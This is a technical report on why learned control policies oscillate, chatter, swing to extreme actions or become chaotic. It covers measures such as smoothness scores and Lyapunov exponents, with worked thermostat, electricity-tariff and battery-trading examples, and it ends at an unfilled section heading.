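# Oscillation and instability in decisions made by learned control policies

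## What does it mean for a learned policy to oscillate?

A learned control policy is a rule for making repeated decisions that a computer finds by trial and error. Traditionally, an engineer would have written the rule. Researchers train such policies to fly drones, make simulated robots walk, help run power grids, set electricity tariffs and choose prices. Many trained policies oscillate, which means their decisions keep reversing even though little in the situation has changed. For example, a motor command jumps up and down many times a second, or a heater goes from full power to nothing and back. The word "oscillation" covers several different problems, and telling them apart requires a few terms from reinforcement learning and control engineering.

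### The parts of the loop

Once a minute, a household thermostat reads the room temperature (the observation) and sets the power of the heater (the action). The policy is whatever rule turns the reading into the setting. Similarly, a utility that sets tomorrow's electricity tariff observes consumption and wholesale costs, and its action is a price.

The simplest policy is one line long: heat in proportion to how cold the room is. A learned policy is usually a neural network, a function with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, and reinforcement learning is the procedure that adjusts them. After every action the training program computes a reward, a single number for how well things are going. For the thermostat it might be minus the distance from 20 degrees, less something for the energy used. Training does not simply go after the next reward, since heating a cold room costs energy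 now and pays off ten minutes later. It aims at the return, the sum of all rewards over an episode, usually discounted:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ is a number a little below 1, so later rewards count for somewhat less.

The return is only known at the end, which makes it hard to learn from. Many algorithms therefore train a second network, the critic, to estimate it. The critic's output Q(s, a) is the estimated return if the controller takes action a in state s and then follows its current policy. In actor-critic training, the critic learns from the rewards while the policy (the actor) adjusts its actions to increase the critic's estimate. *Stabilizing the Q-Gradient Field for Policy Smoothness in Actor-Critic Methods* (2026) describes the slope of the critic's estimate with respect to the action as the policy's learning signal.

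Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning* that this scheme does not account for smoothness. Suppose one thermostat holds the heater at 40% power and another keeps switching it between 30% and 50%. If the room stays at 20 degrees either way, and the reward does not penalize switching, both get the same return.

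A heater on a timer runs in open loop, following a fixed sequence of actions whatever the temperature does. A thermostat runs in closed loop, because each action changes the temperature, which changes the next observation and so the next action. This feedback lets a controller correct for an open window, but it can also sustain an oscillation in which the controller's actions and the room's temperature keep changing in response to each other.

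### Four things that go by the name of instability

Papers on learned policies use "instability" for at least four different things, and a policy can show one of them without the others.

Chatter is oscillation of the action itself, at or near every decision step. The flickering heater chatters, but the temperature may not oscillate, because the walls and the air average out the heat. Chatter strains the equipment. On the quadrotor drone used by Mysore and colleagues, an earlier learned controller sent so much high-frequency signal to the motors that they could overheat, and the extra power draw cut flight time. Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026) still name mechanical wear, energy use and risk to hardware as obstacles to using learned policies on physical robots in *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

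Bang-bang control means using only the largest and smallest actions available, however often the controller switches between them. Many household thermostats work this way, turning the heat on below 19.5 degrees and off above 20.5, and they may switch only a few times an hour. Bang-bang control therefore need not involve rapid switching, or chattering. A controller can also chatter without reaching its limits, for example by flickering a heater between 30% and 50% power.

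When a closed loop fails to settle, the cause lies in the policy and the system together. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definition of stability. The target must be an equilibrium, meaning that a system already there stays there. A system that starts nearby must remain close (stability) or, in the stronger version, converge to the target (asymptotic stability). From here on, closed-loop stability means the stronger version, in which a small disturbance dies out.

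A high return does not guarantee stable behavior. In *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Young and Pugeault (2024) took trained, high-scoring policies for simulated robots and shifted the starting state very slightly. Changing a walking robot's torso angle by 0.0005 degrees was enough to make the runs diverge after about 50 steps, and their total rewards varied widely. Two common actor-critic algorithms, SAC and TD3, produced stable control loops on simple tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart. On the walking and running tasks, every algorithm in the study produced chaotic loops, in which small differences grow exponentially while the motion stays within bounds. None of these systems amplified the disturbance when no controller was acting, so the policies introduced the sensitivity.

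The reward partly explains this chaos. In a follow-up, *GIFT*, Young and Pugeault (2026) note that the usual reward for humanoid walking covers only the height, angle and speed of the torso, so it does not constrain the rest of the body. Chaos of this kind is not strictly oscillation, since nothing has to repeat, and the actions may look quite smooth. The experiments also used jointed bodies with feet that strike the ground. Tariffs and taxes have no such contacts, so the experiments provide little evidence of how often an economic loop would turn chaotic. The warning about rewards does carry over, because a utility that trains a tariff policy on revenue alone leaves consumption free to drift.

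The last use of the word concerns training, where the policy itself keeps changing from one update to the next. The older literature also calls this "chattering". Gordon described it in a 1996 report on SARSA, an algorithm that estimates Q-values for the policy it is currently following and then shifts that policy towards the actions with the highest estimates. When SARSA uses a formula with a few parameters instead of a full table of values, it can switch back and forth between policies for ever. Gordon later proved, in *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation Converges to a Region*, that the parameters still cannot grow without limit. Each policy pulls them towards its own resting point, so the resting point moves whenever the policy changes, but all the resting points lie within a bounded region.

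Bertsekas (2010), in *Pathologies of Temporal Difference Methods in Approximate Dynamic Programming*, dates the first account of the same behaviour in approximate policy iteration to a workshop in April 1996. Policy iteration alternates between estimating the costs of the current policy and switching to whichever policy looks best under that estimate. An example in Bertsekas (2011) needs only two states, two policies and one parameter, r. With a discount factor of 0.9, a cost of −1 (that is, a gain) for staying in the good state, and a better policy that almost always manages to stay there, the better policy looks best whenever r is above about −1.1. But evaluating it gives an r close to −10, where the worse policy looks best. Evaluating the worse policy gives r = 0, which brings back the better one, so the method alternates between them without end. If the method instead moves r gradually,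 in ever smaller steps, r converges to about −1.1 while the policy keeps alternating, which Bertsekas calls chattering.

It was never clear how much harm oscillation did. The best-known suspected case was Tetris, where policy iteration with 22 board features averaged a few thousand points, while a random search over the same features averaged 600,000 to 900,000. Bertsekas first attributed the gap to oscillation between poor policies, but a year later he left the cause open.

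For deep networks, the current term is policy churn, from *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022). In a standard agent learning Atari games, a single training update changed the preferred action in roughly 10% of states. Late in training, when scores had stopped changing, an update still changed it in about 5%. When Schaul and colleagues asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates a 10% change would take, the median guess was 1,000. Each update uses a small batch of examples, and *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) defines churn as the unexpected change an update causes in the network's outputs for states outside that batch. Churn measures how much the policy changes, whether or not it later changes back.

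As a result, performance rises and falls during training, and the last policy may be much worse than the best one. Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, found that the usual ways of picking a final policy can choose one considerably worse than the best. Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, study the related problem of separate training runs of the same algorithm producing policies that behave differently.

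Churn, or change between updates, stops when the policy is frozen. It matters mostly where a policy keeps learning after its release, as a pricing algorithm may. The rest of this report is mainly about chatter, extreme swings and failure to settle, which arise while the policy is in use, so freezing it does not stop them.

### A tracking problem, step by step

A thermostat simple enough to solve by hand shows how a loop starts to oscillate. Let the error e(t) be the target temperature minus the actual one at step t. Each unit of action warms the room by one degree, a negative action cools it, and no heat leaks out. The policy responds in proportion to the error, with a(t) = k·e(t), where the gain k is the strength of the response. Then

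e(t+1) = e(t) − k·e(t) = (1 − k)·e(t)

and everything depends on the factor 1 − k. For a positive k below 1, the error shrinks by the same fraction at each step and never changes sign. At k = 1 it vanishes in one step. Between 1 and 2 the factor is negative but smaller than 1 in size, so the room overshoots, too warm and then too cold, by less each time. At k = 2 the factor is exactly −1. A room one degree too cold becomes one degree too warm, then one degree too cold again, for ever. Above 2 each swing is larger than the last. Vernade and colleagues write the version with many variables as s(t+1) = (A + BK)s(t), with matrices in place of single numbers. The thing to check is the same, namely whether repeating the multiplication shrinks the state.

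Now let the temperature reading arrive one step late. The policy is the same, but it responds to the previous error:

e(t+1) = e(t) − k·e(t−1)

Substituting an error of the form zᵗ into this equation gives z² − z + k = 0, so z = (1 ± √(1 − 4k))/2. Up to k = 1/4, both solutions are real numbers between 0 and 1, and the error fades without oscillating. Above 1/4, the solutions are complex, so the error oscillates around zero. Their magnitude is √k, so the oscillations shrink when k is below 1, stay the same size at k = 1 and grow when k is above 1.

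The table shows how an error of 1 changes over the next four steps. In the delayed case, the error was also 1 on the previous step.

| Gain k | No delay | One step of delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75, 0.56, 0.42, 0.32 | 0.75, 0.50, 0.31, 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.50, 0.25, 0.13, 0.06 | 0.50, 0, −0.25, −0.25 |
| 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, −1, −1, 0 |
| 1.5 | −0.50, 0.25, −0.13, 0.06 | −0.50, −2, −1.25, 1.75 |
| 2 | −1, 1, −1, 1 | −1, −3, −1, 5 |

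The policy in the row for k = 1 is perfect without delay, but with one step of delay it repeats a six-step cycle forever. A second step of delay lowers the stability limit further, to a gain of about 0.62. Delays like this should be common for a utility, which may set today's price using last week's consumption data.

A policy can also oscillate without any delay. Suppose the heater has only two settings, +1 and −1, and the policy picks the one that moves the temperature towards the target. From an error of 0.3 it heats, and the error becomes −0.7. It then cools, the error returns to 0.3, and the cycle repeats. Changing the gain doesn't help, because the policy has no smaller action to take. Adding a third setting of zero would help, because the room could stay at an error of 0.3, whereas the alternating policy has an average absolute error of 0.5. Mysore and colleagues gave trained agents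 a very similar tracking task, and the agents learned something close to the two-setting policy even though they could use the whole range of actions.

An oscillation can come from the policy, through too high a gain or too few actions, from delay, or from the system being controlled. If each unit of action moves the room by b degrees instead of one, the factor becomes 1 − bk. A gain of k = 0.9 works well in a simulator with b = 1, but the same policy diverges in a small room with b = 2.5. In a tariff, b is how strongly customers react to the price, and it could rise over a few years as more of them install devices that respond automatically. Real rooms and customers do not follow a straight-line rule, so the exact limits will not carry over to them. The dependence on delay and on the product of the two strengths, b and k, is much more general.

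Sensor noise adds to the oscillation. Ahn and colleagues split an action's rate of change into one part due to the system's movement and another due to observation errors, and the policy's sensitivity multiplies both. In the thermostat that sensitivity is k, so a sensor reading that wavers by 0.1 degrees changes the heater's output by 0.1k even when the room is exactly at the target temperature.

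Oscillation is sometimes the correct behavior. If the target alternates between 20 and 21 degrees on a schedule that the policy can observe, the only policy with no error alternates between +1 and −1 for as long as the schedule runs. Its record of actions is identical to that of the two-setting heater stuck around its target. A tariff that tracks the cost of supply also has to rise for the evening peak and fall again every night. Ahn and colleagues likewise warn that a remedy that makes the policy less sensitive to every change in its input may also suppress the changes of action that a high return requires.

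## How is oscillation measured?

Most measures of oscillation reduce a record of actions, such as a thermostat's minute-by-minute log of heater settings, to a single number. Others are calculated from the policy itself or from the closed loop. These measures depend on different features, so they can differ on which of two policies oscillates more.

### Measures taken from the record of actions

Let a(t) be the action at step t in a record of T steps. The simplest measure is the mean absolute change:

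mean change = (1/(T − 1)) · Σ |a(t) − a(t−1)|

The mean absolute change between consecutive actions has the units of the action, such as cents per hour for a tariff that changes hourly, which makes it easy to explain to a customer. But it depends only on the total distance the action travels, so a price that rises by 1 cent in each of ten hours scores the same as one that jumps by 10 cents once in that time. Squaring each change before averaging, as Ahn and colleagues do in their smoothing penalty, makes the single jump count ten times as much as the ten small steps together.

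Neither version can tell a steady climb from a zigzag. For that, one can use the second difference, which is the change in the change:

a(t+1) − 2a(t) + a(t−1)

The second difference of the action is zero on a steady climb and twice the size of each change when the action alternates. *Gradient-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Robotic Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) penalizes differences of this kind to reduce zigzagging. *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (Kwak and Hwang, 2026) divides the second difference by tanh(a(t+1) − a(t−1)) plus a small constant, to make it less dependent on the scale of the action. When the action returns to where it was two steps earlier, the divisor is almost zero, so even a tiny zigzag gives a very large value. Both versions miss slow oscillation. For example, a tariff that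 drifts up for a month and then down for a month has second differences near zero.

The smoothness score, Sm, is based on frequencies instead. Any record of actions can be written as a sum of waves, and a standard calculation, the fast Fourier transform, finds the amplitude Mᵢ of the wave at each frequency fᵢ. Mysore and colleagues then weight each amplitude by its frequency:

Sm = (2/(n·f_s)) · Σ Mᵢfᵢ

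Here n is the number of frequencies and f_s is the sampling frequency, the number of actions per second. The highest frequency a record can capture is f_s/2, at which the signal reverses at every step. Engineers previously looked for tall peaks in the spectrum, but Mysore and colleagues found that neural-network controllers sometimes spread their activity over many frequencies without a clear peak.

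Frequency enters the formula only as the ratio fᵢ/f_s, so the score does not depend on how often the policy acts, as Christmann, Luo and colleagues (2024) note in *Benchmarking Smoothness and Reducing High-Frequency Oscillations in Continuous Control Policies*. A policy that switches a heater on or off at every step gets the same Sm whether the steps are a second or an hour apart, though the heater will wear out much sooner with one-second steps.

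A related measure is the share of the signal's energy at high frequencies, which is the sum of Mᵢ² above a cutoff frequency divided by the sum over all frequencies. The share does not measure the size of the oscillation, and someone has to choose the cutoff.

Operators of real equipment and markets can also count events, such as switching operations or price changes per day. Counting needs no mathematics, and it suits switches that wear a little with each operation. However, a count does not measure how large each change is, and if an action can take any value, operators must choose a threshold below which changes are ignored.

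### Four signals on which the measures disagree

Four hypothetical records each last 100 steps. The first alternates between +1 and −1 at every step. The second stays at +1 for 25 steps, at −1 for 50 and at +1 for the last 25. The third moves gradually from +1 to −1 over 50 steps and back over the next 50. The fourth alternates between +0.05 and −0.05 at every step.

| | Mean change | Mean squared change | Mean second difference (size) | Σ Mᵢfᵢ/f_s | Energy above f_s/4 | Changes |
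|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full alternation | 2 | 4 | 4 | 0.5 | 100% | 99 |
| Two jumps | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.37 | 1% | 2 |
| Gradual swing | 0.04 | 0.0016 | 0.0008 | 0.023 | about 0% | 99 |
| Small jitter | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.025 | 100% | 99 |

The frequency column leaves out the common factor 2/n. Since n = 50, the full scores are 0.04 times the values shown. Amplitudes are scaled so that a wave swinging between +1 and −1 has an amplitude of 1, and the constant part of the signal is left out.

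The jitter is two and a half times as bad as the two jumps by mean change, but the jumps are about fifteen times as bad as the jitter by Sm. This is because an abrupt jump contains waves of every frequency, and the fastest ones add up in Sm even though they hold only 1% of the energy. The gradual swing travels as far as the jumps, but its Sm is slightly below that of the jitter, so both measures rate the jitter as worse than the swing.

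Because it squares each change, the mean squared change ranks the two jumps above the jitter, as Sm does, while the mean second difference agrees with the mean change. The energy share cannot distinguish the full alternation from a jitter one-twentieth its size. Counting changes gives the gradual swing as high a count as the full alternation, unless the threshold is above 0.04.

### Why scores do not transfer between papers

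Pendulum is a standard simulated task of swinging up a rod and holding it upright. Mysore and colleagues reported an Sm of 0.0093 on this task for the algorithm SAC without smoothing. Ahn and colleagues reported 0.984 for the same algorithm, task and formula, which is 106 times as high.

The likely cause is the scaling of the amplitudes Mᵢ, which neither paper specifies. The usual software returns unscaled amplitudes that grow with the length of the record. To get the true height of a wave, one has to divide by half the number of steps. A Pendulum episode has 200 steps, so a team that skipped this division would get scores 100 times as high. If that is what happened, the gap should be smaller on tasks with short episodes and larger on tasks with long ones. The published SAC scores fit this pattern:

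| Task | Steps per episode | Mysore and colleagues | Kwak and Hwang | Ratio | Half the steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 50 | 0.0060 | 0.051 | 9 | 25 |
| Pendulum | 200 | 0.0093 | 0.421 | 45 | 100 |
| Ant | up to 1,000 | 0.0065 | 1.715 | 263 | 500 |

The scores for PPO, another common algorithm, give nearly the same ratios: 8, 41 and 246. This explanation is inferred from published numbers, and only the original code could confirm it. It also leaves a factor of two or three unexplained, which could come from differences in training.

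Training can matter that much. Kwak and Hwang work in the same laboratory as Ahn and colleagues and use the same formula, but their score for SAC on Pendulum is less than half as high (0.421 against 0.984), at almost the same return. For PPO on Ant, a four-legged robot, the two papers nearly agree (1.497 and 1.464). A difference in scaling would have shifted both pairs of scores, so the SAC policies or the test conditions probably differed.

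Even with an agreed scaling, Sm depends on the length of the record. With true amplitudes, full alternation scores 1/n, so recording the same behavior for ten times as long divides the score by ten. With unscaled amplitudes, alternation scores the same at any length, but random jitter scores higher in longer records. Sm also scales with the units of the action, so a tariff in cents gets 100 times the score of the same tariff in dollars. The score also depends on whether it is computed from the actions taken, which for SAC and PPO include deliberate randomness during training, or from the policy's average output, as Ahn and colleagues do. It is therefore safest to compare scores within one paper and on one task.

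Research on human movement has a standard measure, dimensionless jerk, that removes some of these dependencies. *Movement Smoothness*, from the documentation of the movement-analysis package monalysa, describes it as the sum of the squared second derivative of a movement's speed, adjusted for the movement's duration and peak speed. A similar measure would make control policies easier to compare. But it would treat a small oscillation and a large one of the same shape as equally bad, which is wrong if the concern is damage.

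### Measuring the policy's sensitivity

A record of actions shows what a policy did under one set of conditions. To predict its behavior with a noisier sensor, researchers measure how strongly its action depends on its observation. The Jacobian, J, is the table of slopes of every action with respect to every observed quantity. Its norm, ‖J‖, is the largest factor by which the policy can multiply a small change in its observation. For the proportional thermostat, this norm is the gain k. The Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of the change in action to the change in observation over all pairs of observations.

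Ahn and colleagues also measured sensitivity directly. At each observation a policy encountered, they added random noise ten times and averaged half the squared change in the action. They scaled the noise to the normal spread of each observed quantity. This avoids a weakness of the plain Jacobian norm ‖J‖, which changes when a temperature is recorded in different units even though the policy's behavior stays the same.

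The Jacobian can be zero even when a policy chatters. The two-setting thermostat from the previous section alternates between errors of 0.3 and −0.7, and its action reverses at every step. Its slope is zero at both errors because a slightly different temperature would give the same setting. The setting changes only at the switching point, which the temperature jumps over. The Jacobian's norm also doesn't determine whether a closed loop is stable. A thermostat with a gain of 1.5 settles when its readings are current and diverges when they arrive one step late, but ‖J‖ is 1.5 in both cases.

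### Lyapunov exponents: do nearby runs separate?

Closed-loop stability concerns what happens to a disturbance, so the natural test is to run the loop twice from almost the same state and watch the gap. If the gap grows or shrinks roughly as e^(λt), the rate λ is a Lyapunov exponent. The maximal exponent is the rate for the fastest-growing direction of disturbance. Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023), in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*, define it as the long-run limit of

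(1/t) · ln(gap at step t / gap at the start)

as the starting gap shrinks to zero. A negative value means that small disturbances die out, and a positive value means that they grow exponentially.

The exponent λ measures whether small differences grow, not how much the action moves. The proportional thermostat multiplies any gap by |1 − k| at each step, so λ = ln|1 − k|. Gains of 0.5 and 1.5 both give −0.69, although the second overshoots the target at every step as it settles. At k = 2, λ is zero even though the temperature swings forever by the same amount. It is also zero for the two-setting thermostat, because two copies that start 0.01 degrees apart stay 0.01 degrees apart while both chatter endlessly.

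A system with several state variables has one exponent for each, and their sum is the rate at which the volume of a small cloud of starting states grows or shrinks. In their 2024 study, Young and Pugeault called a loop chaotic if its maximal exponent was positive and the sum negative, and unstable if both were positive. Wang and colleagues caution that a positive exponent can also come from a state of unstable balance, like a pencil on its point, in a system that is not chaotic. Averaging over many starting states reduces the risk of mistaking such a system for a chaotic one, but does not eliminate it.

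Young and Pugeault tested seven simulated tasks: moving a point mass to a target, balancing a pole on a cart, swinging the pole up, making a two-legged walker stand, walk or run, and making a "cheetah" run. They trained SAC, TD3 and DreamerV3 three times each on every task. DreamerV3 learns a model of its environment and improves its policy on trajectories that the model predicts. For comparison, they also tested a controller that takes no action. For each policy, they started from 20 states, disturbed each state variable by 0.0001 and followed the disturbances for 1,000 steps. Every ten steps they rescaled the disturbances and made them perpendicular again, because they would otherwise all line up with the fastest-growing direction.

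DreamerV3 was mildly chaotic on the point mass and both pole tasks, where SAC and TD3 produced stable loops. On the walker and cheetah tasks, all three were chaotic. The passive controller's maximal exponent was zero on every task, but this is a weak comparison for walking, since a walker without motor commands presumably collapses. The comparison doesn't show whether a better walking policy could avoid the chaos.

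Young and Pugeault also calculated an exponent for the reward. On the three simple tasks, it was negative for every algorithm, including DreamerV3, whose states wandered unpredictably within a region of high reward. Someone who monitored only the reward would not have noticed this wandering. On the walker and cheetah tasks, the reward was chaotic too.

The remedy was an extra term in DreamerV3's training objective. The learned model generates three possible futures from each state, and the term penalizes the policy for how far apart they spread.

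| Task | Exponent before | Exponent after | Reward before | Reward after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass | 0.033 | −0.028 | 870 | 881 |
| Pole balance | 0.025 | 0.023 | 979 | 971 |
| Pole swing-up | 0.015 | 0.024 | 781 | 866 |
| Walker stand | 0.169 | 0.065 | 973 | 962 |
| Walker walk | 0.161 | 0.141 | 949 | 951 |
| Walker run | 0.135 | 0.111 | 646 | 698 |
| Cheetah run | 0.034 | 0.028 | 738 | 675 |

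The exponent fell on six of the seven tasks but became negative only for the point mass. At these average rates, a disturbance to the walking robot takes about 66 steps to grow ten-thousandfold, up from 57, which is a small gain. For the standing robot, the same growth takes 141 steps, up from 55.

When Young and Pugeault added noise to the observations, the penalty improved the reward on four of the six tasks they tested. These included the pole swing-up, where the exponent had risen, but not the standing walker, where it had fallen most. The penalty therefore seems to help with noise, but with only three training runs per task, the results do not show that it does so by lowering the exponent.

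The exponent also limits how well anyone can predict the return. Wang and colleagues proved that the return changes smoothly with the starting state as long as the maximal exponent is below −ln γ, where γ is the discount factor. For γ = 0.99, this threshold is about 0.01, and the guarantee weakens quickly above it. At the walking robot's original exponent of 0.161, making a disturbance a million times smaller guarantees only that the worst-case change in return shrinks by a little more than half.

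More recent work suggests that averages can remain predictable when single runs are not. In *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems*, Rudd-Jones, Musolesi and Pérez-Ortiz (2026) use 1/λ, called the Lyapunov time, as the horizon beyond which predicting a single run becomes meaningless. For the walking robot, that is about six steps. They prove that the distribution of returns can still vary smoothly with the starting state, provided that similar states lead to similar distributions of next states and that discounting outweighs the remaining differences. Random noise often makes the first condition realistic, but a fully observed chaotic system with no randomness does not meet the requirements. A utility might therefore be able to predict its average revenue over a month but not the price at 6 pm next Tuesday.

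### Choosing a measure for wear, customers or stability

A measure of wear should match how the equipment fails. Counting operations suits switches. For motors, Sm is a reasonable but loose proxy. In the drone flights by Mysore and colleagues, an earlier learned controller had an Sm of 0.0043 and drew 22.9 amps, while a conventional controller had an Sm of 0.0004 and drew 8.1 amps. But a policy trained with a penalty on changes over time had almost three times the conventional controller's Sm and drew slightly less current. The same kind of policy also had an Sm about 20 times lower in simulation than in flight. Current or motor temperature, where it can be measured on the real device, is better evidence of wear than any smoothness score.

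The size of price changes, their number and the amount of warning all affect customers. The mean absolute change and the number of changes per day measure the first two in units that people understand. Neither captures a slow swing well. A tariff that rises gradually from its lowest to its highest level has a low Sm and tiny second differences but can still produce a high bill, so reports should also give the range of prices. Sm is a poor choice here because it has no natural unit and doesn't reflect when prices change.

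Measures based on actions alone are not enough to detect a loss of stability, since a chattering loop can keep its temperature close to the target and a chaotic one can have smooth actions. The maximal Lyapunov exponent is a more direct measure because it tracks how fast two almost identical states separate. A simulator can be restarted from two such states, but a city's electricity customers cannot. Wolf, Swift and colleagues showed in *Determining Lyapunov Exponents from a Time Series* (1985) that one recorded run can be enough. Their method finds moments when the system came close to an earlier state and follows how fast the two stretches of the record separate. For a tariff, this would need a long record during which the policy and the customers' habits stayed much the same. The exponent can instead be estimated in a model, but the estimate is only as reliable as the model's representation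 of how customers and equipment respond.

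## Why do learned policies swing between extreme actions?

Full power in one direction or the other is sometimes the best a policy can do. Control engineers work out when this happens mainly by using Pontryagin's maximum principle, a result from the 1950s about the best way to steer a system over time. *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* (Seyde, Gilitschenski et al., 2021) uses the principle to explain why trained policies so often choose actions at the limits of their range.

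### When the best action lies at a limit

Suppose the action a can take any value from −1 to +1, and the state s changes at the rate

ds/dt = f(s) + g(s)·a

Here f(s) is what the system does on its own, and g(s) is how strongly the action pushes it. The action enters linearly, so doubling the heater's power doubles its warming effect. The policy receives a reward r(s) for the state, minus a penalty c(a) for the action.

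The principle adds one more quantity, the costate p, which is how much the total future reward would rise if the state were slightly higher. Since one unit of action moves the state at the rate g(s), the product σ = p·g(s) is the future value of a unit of action. At every moment, the best action is the one that maximizes

σa − c(a)

If the action carries no penalty, this is a straight line in a, and a straight line over an interval is highest at one end. The best action is therefore +1 when σ is positive and −1 when it is negative. The size of σ makes no difference, so even heating that is barely worthwhile should run at full power. With several motors, the problem becomes a linear programme (maximizing a linear function within fixed limits), and the best action sets each motor to one of its own limits.

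If the penalty on an action equals its absolute size, each unit of action adds 1 to the penalty, so acting is worthwhile only when σ is above 1 or below −1. The best policy therefore uses full power, no power or full reverse. *Hidden States as Value Gradients* (2026) gives the example of a spacecraft that coasts to save fuel. With a quadratic penalty, a², each extra unit of action adds more to the penalty than the last, so the best action is σ/2, up to the limit on the action's size.

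| Value of a unit of action (σ) | No cost | Absolute cost | Quadratic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | −1 | 0 | −0.4 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 1.2 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

This argument assumes that the policy can change its action at any instant. Seyde and colleagues consider that a good approximation for their simulated robots, which act 40 to 100 times a second. The assumption can fail for slow decisions. One action of the thermostat in the first section moves the room by up to a degree, so when the error is 0.3, the best action is 0.3, even if heat is free. For hourly or daily decisions, it matters more whether the reward itself is linear in the action.

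### A battery that trades at the market price

A battery's trading profit is linear in this way. Suppose a battery can sell or buy up to 1 megawatt (MW), with a = 1 for selling at full power and a = −1 for buying. The energy in it is worth 50 euros per megawatt-hour (MWh), because that is what it will fetch later. At a market price P, an hour of trading gains

(P − 50)·a

compared with doing nothing. The 50 euros play the role of the costate. At a price of 70, the battery should sell at full power and gain 20 euros. At 51 it should also sell at full power, for a gain of 1 euro, and at 49 it should buy at full power. If the price wobbles between 49 and 51, the best policy reverses the battery completely every hour to earn a euro each time.

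Losses create a range of prices at which the battery should stay idle. Suppose stored energy is worth 50 euros per MWh, and the battery loses a tenth of the energy when charging and another tenth when discharging. Delivering 1 MWh then uses 1.11 MWh of stored energy, worth 55.56 euros, while buying 1 MWh adds only 0.9 MWh, worth 45 euros. Between those two prices, neither trade is profitable. Wear that costs a fixed amount per MWh is also an absolute cost, so it has the same effect. *Optimal control of end-user energy storage* (2012) proves a similar result for the battery's charge level, showing that the battery should charge below one threshold, discharge above another and stay idle in between. Without losses, the two thresholds coincide.

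*MPC-based Reinforcement Learning for Economic Problems with Application to Battery Storage* (Bahari Kordabad, Cai and Gros, 2021) calculated the best policy for a household battery with solar panels. The household bought power at a price of 5 and sold it at 2.5. The best policy was to buy at full power when the battery was almost empty, do nothing between about 5% and 50% charge, and sell at full power above about 55%.

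A quadratic cost changes the answer more. Suppose wear and heat cost 20a² euros an hour. The heat lost in a battery's wiring grows roughly with the square of the current. The profit is now (P − 50)a − 20a², so the best action is (P − 50)/40, up to the limit.

| Price (euros per MWh) | Best power without wear (MW) | Best power with wear (MW) | Profit at that power, after wear (euros) | Profit at full power, after wear (euros) |
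|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 1 | 0.025 | 0.01 | −19 |
| 60 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 | −10 |
| 70 | 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 0 |
| 80 | 1 | 0.75 | 11.25 | 10 |
| 90 | 1 | 1 | 20 | 20 |

A policy trained without the wear term would therefore appear to gain 1 euro at a price of 51 while its owner lost 19. But even with the wear term, the battery should use full power when the price is above 90 or below 10. A quadratic cost depends on the power used, not on whether the battery reverses, so large price swings would still cause full reversals.

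The battery's effect on the price works the same way as wear. If each megawatt the battery sells lowers the price by 20 euros, it earns (P − 20a)·a, which gives the same table. *The Reliability Value of Storage in a Volatile Environment* (2011) studies a reserve that covers power shortfalls. If the cost of a shortfall is proportional to its size, the best policy covers as much of each shortfall as possible. If large shortfalls are disproportionately costly, the best policy holds some energy back.

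Tariffs can have the same problem. If a simulator keeps consumption fixed, revenue is proportional to price, so the best tariff is the highest one allowed. If customers instead buy 100 − p units at price p, revenue is p(100 − p), which peaks at a price of 50. A policy that keeps the tariff at its upper limit may do so only because the simulated customers don't respond to price.

### When the principle leaves the action open

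When σ is zero, the line σa is flat and every action looks equally good. If σ is zero only for an instant, the policy is switching from one limit to the other. Control engineers call a longer stretch a singular arc, and they need further conditions to find the action there.

One example is a room that leaks heat, with free heating and a reward that falls as the temperature moves away from 20 degrees. Once the room is at 20, a little more heat has no value, so σ is zero. Only the power that replaces the lost heat, say 40% of the maximum, keeps it there. A heater that can only be fully on or off can approximate this by being on 40% of the time. Faster switching keeps the temperature closer to 20 degrees, so in continuous time there is no best switching speed.

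An optimal policy can switch between extremes infinitely many times, even when every intermediate action is available. The standard example is Fuller's problem, in which a cart can accelerate at any rate between −1 and +1 and must come to rest at a target at a fixed time while minimising its total squared distance from the target. *Problem Set #11 (with Solutions)* (Chachuat, 2009) includes a version as an exercise. If the switching function σ stays at zero, all its time derivatives must also be zero, which forces the cart's position, speed and acceleration to zero in turn. The only singular arc is therefore to sit still at the target. To get there, the best policy alternates between full acceleration forwards and backwards, with each burst about a quarter as long as the last, so infinitely many switches fit into a finite time.

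*Regularization of chattering phenomena via bounded variation controls*, by Caponigro, Ghezzi and colleagues, points out that such solutions are common in optimal control. To measure how little the endless switching helps, the paper adds a penalty on the total variation of the cart's thrust, meaning the sum of all its changes. For a cart that starts at the target with a speed of 1, the minimum of the objective is about 0.27. A small penalty cut the total variation from infinity to 3.0 and raised the objective by 0.0003, or roughly 0.1%. A penalty ten times as large cut the total variation to 1.5 and raised the objective by about 2%.

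A policy that acts in steps can reverse at every step, though it cannot switch infinitely often. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) describes a drone that alternates between maximum and minimum thrust while flying through the middle of a narrow gate. It proposes letting the controller also consider the thrust midway between them, much like giving the two-setting heater a third setting of zero.

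### Do simulated robots need anything but the extremes?

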